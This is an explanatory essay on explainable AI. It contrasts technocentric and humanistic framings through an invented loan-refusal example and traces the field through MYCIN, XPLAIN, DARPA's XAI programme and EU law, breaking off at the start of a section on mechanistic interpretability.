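# Technocentric and Humanistic Approaches to Explainable AI, and Why Mechanistic Explanations Dominate

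## What the two framings are, shown on one loan decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research and methods that aim to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. The field exists because many of the systems that now help decide on loans, hospital care and job applications learn their rules from data. A learned model can contain millions of interacting numbers, and even its developers often cannot tell from them why one applicant scored high and another low. Researchers call such a model a black box. They have developed many techniques for explaining black boxes, but some researchers doubt that these techniques explain the right thing.

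In *XAIxArts Manifesto*, a call by artists and researchers for explainable AI that draws on the arts, Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write that explanations have "predominantly been technocentric - mechanistic or productivity oriented". They mean that most explanations describe how a model works or the reasoning behind one of its decisions, or are meant to improve efficiency.

The evidence behind the word "predominantly" is thin. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues cite one work for it, Guidotti and colleagues' *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018). That survey sorts methods by the kind of black-box problem each one solves and does not count how often each kind of explanation appears. It could hardly show which kind predominates, because it covers only methods for opening black boxes and leaves out work that explains AI by other means. It does give the criticism some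 support, since few of the works it reviews account for the user's level of expertise. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues also say that current approaches typically come from engineering and human-computer interaction laboratories and from large technology companies, but they give no source. The claim that one kind predominates may still be right, but testing it requires defining its terms carefully.

### What each framing counts as success

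The technocentric framing treats explanation as mainly a technical task of revealing how the model works or making its users more productive. Explanations are about the model or one of its outputs. An explanation succeeds if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed, or if people work faster or more accurately with it.

In the humanistic framing, an explanation is judged by what it means to particular people, given their context and values. This means there is more to explain than the model. Someone who has been refused a loan may want to understand the bank, the data it holds and the people who chose its decision rule. Even a completely faithful account of the model can leave these out.

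*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on explaining how software identifies fake reviews, presents the conflict between these standards as a dilemma. An explanation can accurately describe what causes the model's output and still make sense to no one. If it instead follows the habits of human explanation, people may find it useful and persuasive, but that doesn't guarantee it is faithful to the model.

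"Technocentric" describes explanations that show how a model works and also serve productivity, but an explanation can do one without the other. A confidence score beside each application might help a loan officer get through the pile faster while revealing nothing about how the model works. An accurate diagram of the model's internal parts might slow everyone down. That mechanistic explanations are common and that productivity drives the field are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

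The terms "human-centred" and "humanistic" also differ in meaning. *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI* (2025) draws on a design framework that calls for high levels of both human control and automation "in order to improve human performance". A tool that met this standard would be both human-centred and productivity-oriented. The computer scientists Ehsan and Riedl (2020) use the label differently in *Human-centered Explainable AI*. They start by asking who the human is, and answer by looking at people's values, their interactions with one another and the social setting of the system. Their approach is much closer to the manifesto's.

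*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) defines explainable AI as the research field that develops and applies algorithms to explain the outputs of AI systems. This definition makes the field technical, so calling it technocentric is almost a tautology. Even so, the same paper criticizes the technical focus for often neglecting what the people concerned are trying to achieve. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues prefer a definition that covers everything that makes a model understandable, including information about its data and performance, and they extend it to energy use and effects on society. Technical explanations could have been less dominant only if the field is defined this broadly.

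### A refusal and its attribution

One invented case can carry every kind of explanation at issue. A lender's model looks at two facts about an applicant, whether her income is low and whether she has missed a payment, and returns a probability of approval:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate income | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Low income | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The lender grants loans to applicants who score 0.45 or above. This applicant has a low income and a missed payment. She scores 0.10, so the lender refuses her application.

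A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a version called SHAP, which uses Shapley values from cooperative game theory. Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are the two facts, and the payoff is the fall from 0.70, the score of someone with neither problem, to 0.10.

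The difficulty is that each fact's effect depends on which one enters first. Low income costs 0.20 on a clean record and 0.30 on a record that already shows a missed payment. The Shapley method works through every order and takes the average:

| Order | Low income | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Missed payment first | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 | 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 | −0.60 |
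| Average | −0.25 | −0.35 | −0.60 |

In general, for a set F of features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S to go on. With two features both weights equal one half, which gives the plain average in the table. Two yes-or-no features need four outputs of the model. Twenty would need more than a million, so Lundberg and Lee also supply ways to estimate the shares from a sample of queries. Some of these need nothing from the model except its answers.

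The method appeals because Lundberg and Lee show that only one additive attribution has all three of these properties: the baseline and the shares add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. But the result holds only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. The calculation above compares the applicant with a person who has neither problem, while SHAP starts from the model's average prediction. If all four kinds of applicant were equally common, that average would be 0.425, and the shares would be about −0.14 for income and −0.19 for the missed payment, even though the model and the refusal are the same in both calculations.

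The applicant learns from the attribution how much each fact moved her score away from a baseline, but not what would have got her the loan or whether income ought to count. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) warns that people tend to extrapolate from the reasons for one decision to a general rule. She might wrongly conclude that low income always lowers a score by 25 points, when it lowers the score of a neighbour with a clean record by 20.

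### Counterfactuals and components

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives it this form: the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had had other values, with everything else constant, it would have returned score p′. The paper's example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have been approved on £45,000.

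For the invented applicant, the counterfactual is that she would have scored 0.50 and received the loan if she had missed no payment. An adequate income alone would have raised her score only to 0.40, and she would still have been refused. So the attribution assigns 25 of the 60 lost points to income, while the counterfactual shows that a higher income alone would not have changed the decision. Both are correct, because the attribution measures how much each factor lowered her score rather than which changes would have got her the loan.

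Wachter and colleagues contrast their proposal with the existing literature, in which "explanation" typically meant an attempt to convey the internal state or logic of an algorithm. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model, so giving one doesn't require opening the black box. They want explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Their ideal is the smallest change that alters the result, but they concede that this may not be the most helpful change, since some facts about a person are easier to change than others. In the loan case, the change that would have worked lies in the past, and changing the fact the applicant might still alter would not be enough.

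How an explanation is presented also matters. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study in which experts assessed explanations against European data protection law, included a credit decision with a counterfactual rule. The rule gave "good credit class" if the value for the checking account exceeded 0.50 and all else stayed the same, but it gave no currency or unit for the 0.50. The experts had to judge, among other things, whether the explanation would let the person effectively contest the decision.

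Selbst and Barocas doubt that counterfactuals help people much in contesting decisions. They point out that even Wachter and colleagues concede that a challenge probably requires some understanding of the decision's logic. Selbst and Barocas see the real use of a counterfactual as helping people do better under rules they must accept, which shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people it affects. Their objection has force here because, if the applicant's complaint is that the lender punishes poverty, advice about her payment record does not address it.

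Now suppose the model is a small neural network, and a researcher examines its internal units and finds three. The first responds to low income and lowers the starting score of 0.70 by 0.20. The second responds to a missed payment and lowers it by 0.30. The third becomes active only when both problems are present, and lowers the score by a further 0.10. To check this, she switches the third unit off. The applicant's score rises from 0.10 to 0.20, while the scores of people with only one of the problems stay the same. This is an explanation by internal components, which shows which steps inside the model produced the score.

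It also shows that the extra 0.10 belongs to the combination of the two facts, which the Shapley attribution hid by splitting it evenly, 0.05 to each. A different network could hold four units, one for each cell of the table of scores, and look up the answer. Its outputs would be identical, and so would every attribution and counterfactual derived from them. An engineer could tell the two networks apart only by inspecting their parts. That difference may matter a great deal to an engineer who has to repair or extend the model, but it is hard to see how the applicant would use it.

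### The rule and the people behind it

None of these explanations gives a reason for the rule. Selbst and Barocas separate two problems that people usually conflate when they call for explanation. A model is inscrutable if people cannot understand it even when they can inspect it. It is nonintuitive if they can understand it but find that it relies on statistical relationships that make no sense to them. A good description solves the first problem, but the second requires a justification.

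The lender might justify its rule by saying that past borrowers with low incomes or missed payments defaulted more often, that those with both defaulted far more often, and that it is not allowed to price loans so that careful borrowers pay for the rest. This explains why the lender uses the rule and gives the applicant something to dispute. She can ask whether the old data reflect hard times that have passed, or whether it is fair to judge her by what other people did. The justification does not explain how the model arrived at 0.10 for her.

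In practice, people often skip this step and rely on intuition for the justification. Selbst and Barocas discuss a model of pneumonia risk that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors immediately saw a problem. Asthma patients did do better in the data, but because they came to hospital sooner and received more attention there. The description of the model exposed the error only because its readers already knew about asthma. Had the model relied on skin cancer instead, they argue, nobody would have known how to interpret it. Missed payments are like asthma, since almost anyone can explain why they would predict default, but the explanation might be wrong. Where intuition fails, Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

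The remaining explanation is "social transparency", which *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes as annotating an AI output with who did what, when and why. In the loan case, the record might show that a credit manager raised the cut-off to 0.45 in March after a bad quarter, that loan officers had since overridden the model for 12 applicants with the same two problems, and that 10 of the 12 were repaying on time. These numbers are invented too, but a lender could keep such a record without changing its model, even if no one could inspect it. The applicant learns who is answerable for the refusal and how people in her position have fared. She does not learn how the model computes its score. The 12 may also not be typical, since officers presumably chose the applicants they trusted.

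Projects do not divide neatly into technocentric ones that use attribution, counterfactuals and components, and humanistic ones that use the rest. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) treats explanation as a design process that begins with who needs it, then settles what to explain and how to deliver it. Its example is a hospital model that predicts whether patients with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. Because the user is a clinician with little time and the hospital has little money, the paper chooses SHAP, an attribution method, and shows the results as a ranked bar chart.

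The calculation is the same one that produced −0.25 and −0.35 above, but the reason for choosing it and the concerns listed with it are different. For example, the design leaves out the patient, and a feature such as earlier hospital stays may be a proxy for poverty. Because the case is a thought experiment, it shows that the framings can be combined in principle, but not that clinicians would understand the chart. It does show that a paper's use of an attribution method does not reliably indicate its framing.

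### What "mechanistic" means

The manifesto uses "mechanistic" broadly, for any account of how a model functions or reached an output. Among researchers who study the insides of neural networks the word has other uses. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four:

- research that finds the causal mechanisms which lead from a network's input to its output, at the level of the representations in between;
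- any research that describes the internals of a model, such as its weights or the activity of its units;
- any research from one particular community, which grew up around the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" after 2020;
- all research on the interpretability of AI, and of language models above all.

The strict causal sense rules out tests that only compare inputs with outputs, as well as descriptions of a model's internals that show correlation but not cause. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a language model that continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B". A mechanistic account identifies components that search for an earlier "A", working together with others that attend to whatever followed it. Some researchers want to go further and require a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most early work in the area.

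The community sense and the whole-field sense depend on who did the research and where it belongs, so they cannot sort kinds of explanation. The other senses can, and they sort the loan explanations as follows:

| Explanation of the refusal | Critics' broad sense | Any study of internals | Strict causal sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution from inputs and outputs | Yes | No | No |
| Counterfactual | Arguably | No | No |
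| Internal units, tested by switching one off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lender's justification of the rule | No | No | No |
| Who set the rule, and how others fared | No | No | No |

The counterfactual is a borderline case. It gives a reason for a specific decision, and the manifesto counts such reasons as technocentric, but its inventors designed it so that nobody would need to describe how the model works.

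Attribution is the most important case for the dominance claim. It is mechanistic in the critics' sense because it accounts for how the model reached an output, but it fails the strict causal test because two networks with entirely different parts receive the same attributions if their outputs agree. Dhar and colleagues classify SHAP, an attribution method, as "behavioural" and reserve "mechanistic" for methods that uncover internal structures. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the researcher Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency methods, which are attributions for images that highlight the pixels that mattered. The critics' term therefore includes methods that the narrower term was meant to exclude.

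The distinction between attribution and mechanistic methods has since become less clear. Some attribution methods use a network's internals, by reading its gradients or passing contributions backwards through its layers, though they still end by assigning each input a share of the result. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that the mechanistic interpretability community has readopted gradient-based attribution.

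Whether mechanistic explanations dominate therefore depends on what "mechanistic" means. Suppose nine in ten published explanations were attributions like the one for the loan, and one in ten traced internal causes. Mechanistic explanations would dominate in the manifesto's sense but make up only a tenth of the total in the strict causal sense. In the sense that covers all interpretability research, they would dominate whatever the counts were, because every paper would qualify.

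## How early systems, funders and law defined a good explanation

### MYCIN's rules and their missing reasons

The lender in the invented loan case could show how its model reached 0.10 without giving a reason for its rule. Researchers faced the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University designed to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Shortliffe doubted that doctors would accept advice they could not check, so MYCIN had what *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* calls a significant explanation component, decades before the term XAI became common.

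MYCIN held several hundred rules. One rule identified an organism as *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.7, if the patient had bacteria in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut. To identify an organism, MYCIN worked backwards. It searched for rules that ended in an identity, then tried to establish each of their conditions from further rules or the doctor's answers.

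When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule it was trying to apply, with the conditions it had already established and the one the doctor's answer would settle. A second WHY displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. The doctor could also type HOW and name a conclusion, and MYCIN would list the rules that had produced it. These explanations were faithful almost by construction, because MYCIN displayed the same rules it reasoned with.

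William Clancey, also at Stanford, tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and found that the replays lacked the reasons behind them. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could repeat the rule but not explain it, because the program did not contain the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth and stains them permanently. Even this causal explanation relies on a judgement that stained teeth matter enough to rule out the drug. A doctor who knows the reason can also see when to break the rule, for instance when nothing else will save the child.

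Clancey also found unstated reasoning in the order of the conditions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, so that MYCIN would never ask whether a small child drank. The person who wrote the rule knew this, but a student reading the trace saw only two conditions and could not tell that alcoholism was medical evidence while the age check was there to prevent a pointless question.

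At MIT, William Swartout reached a similar conclusion with a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. An earlier version could translate its own code into English, which showed that it lowered the dose when the patient's blood calcium was high, but not why. The programmers had known the reason but left it out because the program ran without it.

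Swartout's solution, described in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have a computer write the advice program and record its reasons. XPLAIN started with two kinds of knowledge. The first was facts about causes, such as that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. The second was general principles of treatment, such as that a doctor should lower a drug's dose when the patient has a condition that adds to the drug's danger. An automatic programmer started from the goal of administering digitalis and used these facts and principles to break it into smaller steps, until it reached code. Because XPLAIN saved every step, it could trace a line of code back to the principle and facts behind it, and show the doctor that the program lowered the dose because high calcium and digitalis both make the same dangerous rhythm more likely.

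This was a justification, which MYCIN could not provide, but it had two limits. Somebody had to write out all the facts and principles in advance, and XPLAIN could cite a principle but not defend it. A version of XPLAIN for loans could show the refused applicant that people with both problems default more often and that the lender's policy is to avoid defaults. If she objected that the policy was unfair, the program could not defend the policy. Swartout had shown that engineers could build some justification into a system, and in doing so he had made justification an engineering task.

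### Suchman's photocopier and Agre's vocabulary

In both MYCIN and XPLAIN, an explanation is information the machine already holds and provides on request. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, challenged this view in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She filmed pairs of first-time users trying to make copies on a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each kind of job. The system displayed instructions one at a time and inferred which step the users had reached from events such as a pressed button or an opened cover.

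Suchman's transcripts set everything the users said and did beside the few events the machine could detect. What the machine registered often didn't match what the users were doing. A pair might repeat an action because the first copies had come out wrong, while the machine registered the action as the next step of the plan and displayed the next instruction. The users, who couldn't see this error, took the new instruction as a sign that all was well, and the machine couldn't detect their confusion.

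From this she argued that people use plans as one resource among others in responding to their circumstances, and that plans do not determine what they do. A canoeist, for example, may plan a route down some rapids but relies on skill once in the water. Similarly, a reader of instructions or an explanation has to work out what the words refer to in the situation at hand. In conversation, a listener can frown or ask, and the speaker can try again. The refused applicant may read "missed payment" and think of a phone bill she successfully disputed. She has to ask to find out whether the lender means that bill, and a table of attributions gives her no way to do so.

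Suchman studied a few people using one machine, which gave instructions rather than explanations of a learned model. Her work is a reason to examine the exchange between user and machine as well as the text of an explanation, but it does not show how often explanations of AI go wrong in this way.

Philip Agre made a related argument as an AI researcher. As a student at MIT, he had worked with David Chapman on Pengi, a program that played a video game without a stored plan. It responded to objects according to their current role, such as "the bee I am chasing". In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), Agre tried to explain why criticism so rarely changed the field. He thought that AI's central terms each had two meanings. "Planning" meant both an exact procedure in a program and anything people do when they look ahead. When a critic objected that human planning was richer than the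 procedure, researchers could treat this as a request for another feature. They also gave little weight to critics who had no working program to show.

Agre wanted researchers to keep building systems while questioning the assumptions in their vocabulary, and to treat recurring technical problems as signs that an assumption was wrong. Ehsan and Riedl later took up this proposal for XAI. Agre was writing about AI in general, from his own experience, but "explanation" fits his description well. In XAI the word covers both an algorithm's output and what a person wants when she asks why. If he was right, engineers who hear that explanation depends on people will tend to add people to the design as another component.

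### DARPA's programme

The term XAI became common through a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which published its call for proposals in August 2016. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the history of the field as a trade-off between performance and explainability. In this account, early systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so a trace of their steps could serve as an explanation, but they were expensive to build and failed in the real world. Machine learning worked better but was harder to explain. DARPA wanted new techniques that would make machine learning explainable while keeping its performance.

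The stated aim of DARPA's explainable AI program was to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, not to reveal mechanisms for their own sake. Its typical users were an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue and an operator deciding how to use an autonomous system on future missions. Both use the system to do their jobs, unlike a loan applicant, who is the subject of a decision the system helps to make.

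DARPA also did not require an explanation to describe the model's insides. In its call, it suggested three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn features people can name, using models with a more readable structure, and experimenting on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation. It even suggested that storytelling techniques might "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), the programme's manager David Gunning and his colleague David Aha add that DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" partly because it was interested in the psychology of explanation. They also repeat the lesson of the expert systems, that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

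The programme's organisation gives a different impression. Gunning (2016) told bidders in his briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, to expect 8 to 12 engineering teams, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and one psychology team. DARPA eventually chose 11 engineering teams and one psychology team. Each engineering team had to combine machine learning with human-computer interaction, so the 11 were not purely technical. But the psychology team was to summarise existing theories, turn them into a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, and advise the other teams.

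The timetable made even the psychologists' advice less useful to the engineering teams, who had to demonstrate prototypes at 6 and 12 months. The psychologists' final summary of theories was due only after 12 months, so the teams could not wait for it. The psychologists probably had more influence on DARPA's tests than on the systems' design, since they helped the programme's evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, prepare the first round of tests. Clancey, one of the psychologists, describes the group's task in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* as formulating psychological models of explanation and presenting them to AI researchers.

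DARPA's budget for the programme came to about $73 million for fiscal years 2017 to 2020, if Congress granted the 2020 request in full. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (February 2018) gives $11.1 million for 2017. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. The total excludes the programme's final year, and the documents do not divide the money between engineering and psychology.

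DARPA evaluated explanations by testing them with users. Gunning and Aha write that automatic scoring would be convenient, but that the effectiveness of explanations depends on how they help users. DARPA's framework measured whether users found an explanation clear and useful, could predict what the system would do, performed their task better, and trusted the system when they should. The ability to correct the system's mistakes earned "extra credit". The experiments compared people who worked with explanations, with partial explanations, without explanations, and with a standard system that could not explain itself.

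All of these measures concern someone operating the system. They don't cover whether a person affected by a decision could dispute it, or whether the system should be making that decision at all. That is reasonable for an analyst's software, but as a general definition of a good explanation it omits most of the concerns of the humanistic approach, even though the experiments included thousands of people.

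By the end of the programme, about 12,700 people had taken part in its studies. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme's last manager, Turek, about 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for example on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse.

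Two of the projects show how broadly "explanation" could be defined. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a classifier of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists examples of what it had learned. The radiologists became better at predicting the classifier's output than at predicting the condition itself, so by DARPA's measure they understood the software well, whether or not this improved their diagnoses. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, used explanation algorithms to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence. This raised its accuracy on pictures of birds from 82.3% to 85.0% without any user having to read an explanation.

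*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective on what succeeded and what failed. The computational model of explanation proved too ambitious, and the psychologists produced descriptive models instead. DARPA also dropped its plan to test every team on common problems, because it learned more from a variety of settings. The managers concluded that no single solution exists, since a doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They found that the most effective teams combined computer science with human-computer interaction or experimental psychology. Although the programme had initially given psychology a separate team, it ended by recommending that engineers and psychologists work together. It still delivered its results as a software toolkit.

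### LIME and SHAP as ready-made explanations

In 2016, DARPA cited LIME, among other works, as a promising direction. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had introduced the method earlier that year in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. LIME explains one output of a model without looking inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on them to get scores. It then fits a simple model to those scores, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The simple model is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation.

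The loan model has only four possible applicants, so this can be done by hand. If the real applicant counts fully, someone who differs from her in one fact counts half, and someone who differs in both counts a quarter, the weighted sum that best fits the four scores takes off about 0.27 for low income and 0.37 for a missed payment. If all four count equally, it takes off 0.25 and 0.35, the same as the Shapley shares. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of how much to count the other applicants.

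LIME and the general version of SHAP need only the model's outputs. Lundberg and Lee showed that, with a particular set of weights, LIME's fitting procedure yields Shapley values. DARPA funded methods of this type because they "could apply to almost any machine learning application". By contrast, MYCIN's WHY command worked only on programs made of MYCIN-like rules, and XPLAIN could justify only programs it had generated.

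Both methods also came as free packages for Python, the language most machine-learning engineers use. A user could get a chart from a trained model with a few lines of code. SHAP later gained a fast, exact procedure for models built from decision trees, which are common in credit scoring and other work with tables of data. No such package can produce the social record described for the loan, because someone at the lender would have to keep track of who set the cut-off and what happened to earlier applicants.

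*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* finds it ironic that researchers respond to a model too complex to understand by adding a second complex algorithm. This approach appeals to engineers because it leaves the original model unchanged, so they can get an explanation without rebuilding the model or losing accuracy.

### What European law asks for

Law might have led the field to define a good explanation differently, because it starts from the person affected. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether to put more weight on "logic", which suggests describing a mechanism, or on "meaningful",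 which suggests making sense to a reader. Wachter and colleagues proposed their counterfactuals partly in response to this law.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, the company cited trade secrecy.

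The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

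The lender therefore could not satisfy the law by giving the loan applicant its network's weights or a list of its internal units. It might satisfy it by telling her that it considers income and payment history, and that with a clean record she would have scored 0.50 and passed the 0.45 cut-off. The law requires a mechanistic explanation in the broad sense, because the principles must be those "actually applied", so a plausible but invented explanation would not comply. It requires this so that people can use their other rights under the GDPR, including the right to contest the decision. Even after the judgment, the lender has to describe its rule but not justify it, a distinction that Selbst and Barocas draw.

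The right is limited to decisions made solely by automated means, so a lender whose officers review each score might claim to be exempt. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that the score itself can count as the decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This applies even if the decision was not fully automatic. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes. Compared with the GDPR, Article 86 requires less explanation of the model and more of the organisation's decision-making. The lender would have to say whether an officer could overrule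 the score and what else counted towards the decision, but it would still not have to justify the 0.45.

It is now less clear when this right begins. The AI Act's main application date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has since delayed the obligations for high-risk systems such as those used for credit scoring to December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026, but the text also leaves room for a later start. A lender could argue that the provision classifying systems as high-risk is itself delayed, so there is no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover until 2 December 2027. An applicant could answer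 that Article 86 refers directly to the list that contains credit scoring.

### What could have made mechanistic explanation dominant

Calls for proposals, budgets and judgments are good evidence of what institutions asked for, what they paid for and the order of events. They reveal little about why individual researchers chose one method over another, and they cannot show how the field would have developed under a different funder. Dates can still rule out some causes. Article 86 and the ruling in C-203/22 came years after LIME and SHAP, so they cannot have caused the spread of either method. The GDPR, adopted in 2016, could have increased demand for explanations, but its wording did not favour attributions over other kinds of explanation.

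DARPA's goals cannot be the origin either. LIME appeared before the agency called for proposals, and the programme began only in May 2017, the month Lundberg and Lee posted SHAP. DARPA's tens of millions of dollars very likely enlarged an existing line of work. Its goals also fit only half of the critics' charge. The agency wanted people to perform better when working with AI, which is the productivity side of the technocentric framing, but it was willing to accept any kind of explanation that achieved this.

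Measurability has better support in the documents. DARPA's call described three levels of testing. Developers could run fully automated tests "immediately and often", crowd-work tests perhaps once a month, and intensive tests with people doing complex tasks once a year. A researcher who adjusts a method after every test will mostly be responding to the automated ones, even if everybody agrees that the yearly test matters most. Automated tests can check whether an explanation matches the model, but can hardly check whether it means anything to a refused applicant. The testing schedule could therefore have favored technocentric methods even if no researcher held technocentric views, though this is an inference from the plan, and the teams may have worked differently.

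The demand for reusable software had a similar effect. DARPA asked for source code, preferred open-source licences and wanted test problems general enough to suit several approaches, so that no project would have a "unique, tailored problem". It also encouraged teams to avoid depending on "human-intensive knowledge engineering", which had let XPLAIN give justifications. These requirements were sensible for a programme that wanted results others could use, but they made it hard to propose an explanation tied to one workplace and its history. Reusability is not unique to attribution, however, because existing software packages also search for counterfactuals. Any advantage attribution has over counterfactuals must come from something else, perhaps its head start.

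Companies have reason to explain models to their own engineers but to withhold explanations from outsiders. Engineers want to know how a model works so that they can repair it. A 2020 study by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, quoted by Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, found that most explanations in deployed systems served machine-learning engineers debugging the model, not the people it affected. Dun & Bradstreet Austria tried hard to keep its method secret from outsiders, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* points out that even a simple counterfactual can reveal a bank's income threshold. If companies shaped the field, they would have encouraged mechanistic explanation for their own staff and as little explanation as possible for everyone else.

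In *Making Power Explicable in AI*, Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) treat causes of this kind as symptoms of who holds power over AI. Explainability entered AI ethics as a means of oversight, so its main audience should be people outside the technical professions. Jin and colleagues argue that this audience comes last in practice because the people with power over AI do not represent the public or those whom AI affects most, and no ethical power is strong enough to counter them. Engineers who develop explanations for other engineers also have a conflict of interest, since engineers are among the people the explanations should help hold to account.

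Their evidence includes four cases from the research of Jin and Hamarneh, who develop explanations for medical images. In one, neurosurgeons viewed brain scans in which an attribution method had coloured the regions that mattered for grading a tumour. One surgeon wondered whether the red area marked dead tissue, an important sign, but decided it could not, because a larger patch of dead tissue elsewhere had no colour. "The color maps were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything," the surgeon said. Jin and colleagues also cite interviews by Chinasa Okolo and Hongjin Lin with 12 practitioners on social-good projects in the Global South, many of whom used XAI mainly because it helped them publish papers.

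These cases are good evidence that explanations often fail the people they are meant for, but weaker evidence that power is the reason. The developer of a colour map that confuses a surgeon may have tested it on photographs of insects, where it works well enough. A practitioner who adds an attribution chart to please reviewers is responding to an incentive, which may or may not count as power depending on how broadly the word is defined. If power includes every incentive, budget and habit in the field, the argument is hard to refute but adds little to the causes listed above. It adds most by asking who chooses what the tests measure, which the other explanations don't address. DARPA chose to focus on analysts and operators, and nobody in the loan applicant's position had a say.

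Jin and colleagues therefore want developers to ask "for whom?" and "who can be put at risk?" at every design choice, and they want research on the limits of algorithms to receive as much money and attention as research on their performance. A funder could try the first proposal on a small scale by letting refused applicants, or patients, write the success criteria for some of its projects and leaving the rest as they are. If the two groups of projects then produced different kinds of explanation with the same engineers and software, that would support the power argument in a way that documents cannot.

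## How mechanistic interpretability grew and what it has delivered

In March 2020, while DARPA was still funding explanations meant to help analysts and operators, researchers at OpenAI began publishing attempts to work out what each part of a neural network computes. This work became mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote an early definition that compares it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers in the field inspect a model's parts and intervene on them, as the strict causal sense of "mechanistic" requires. If explainable AI does favor mechanistic explanations, this field is where they have had the best chance to prove useful.

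### How an induction head completes "ABABA"

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and its components read from these lists and add to them, layer by layer. Some components, called attention heads, carry information from one token's list to another's.

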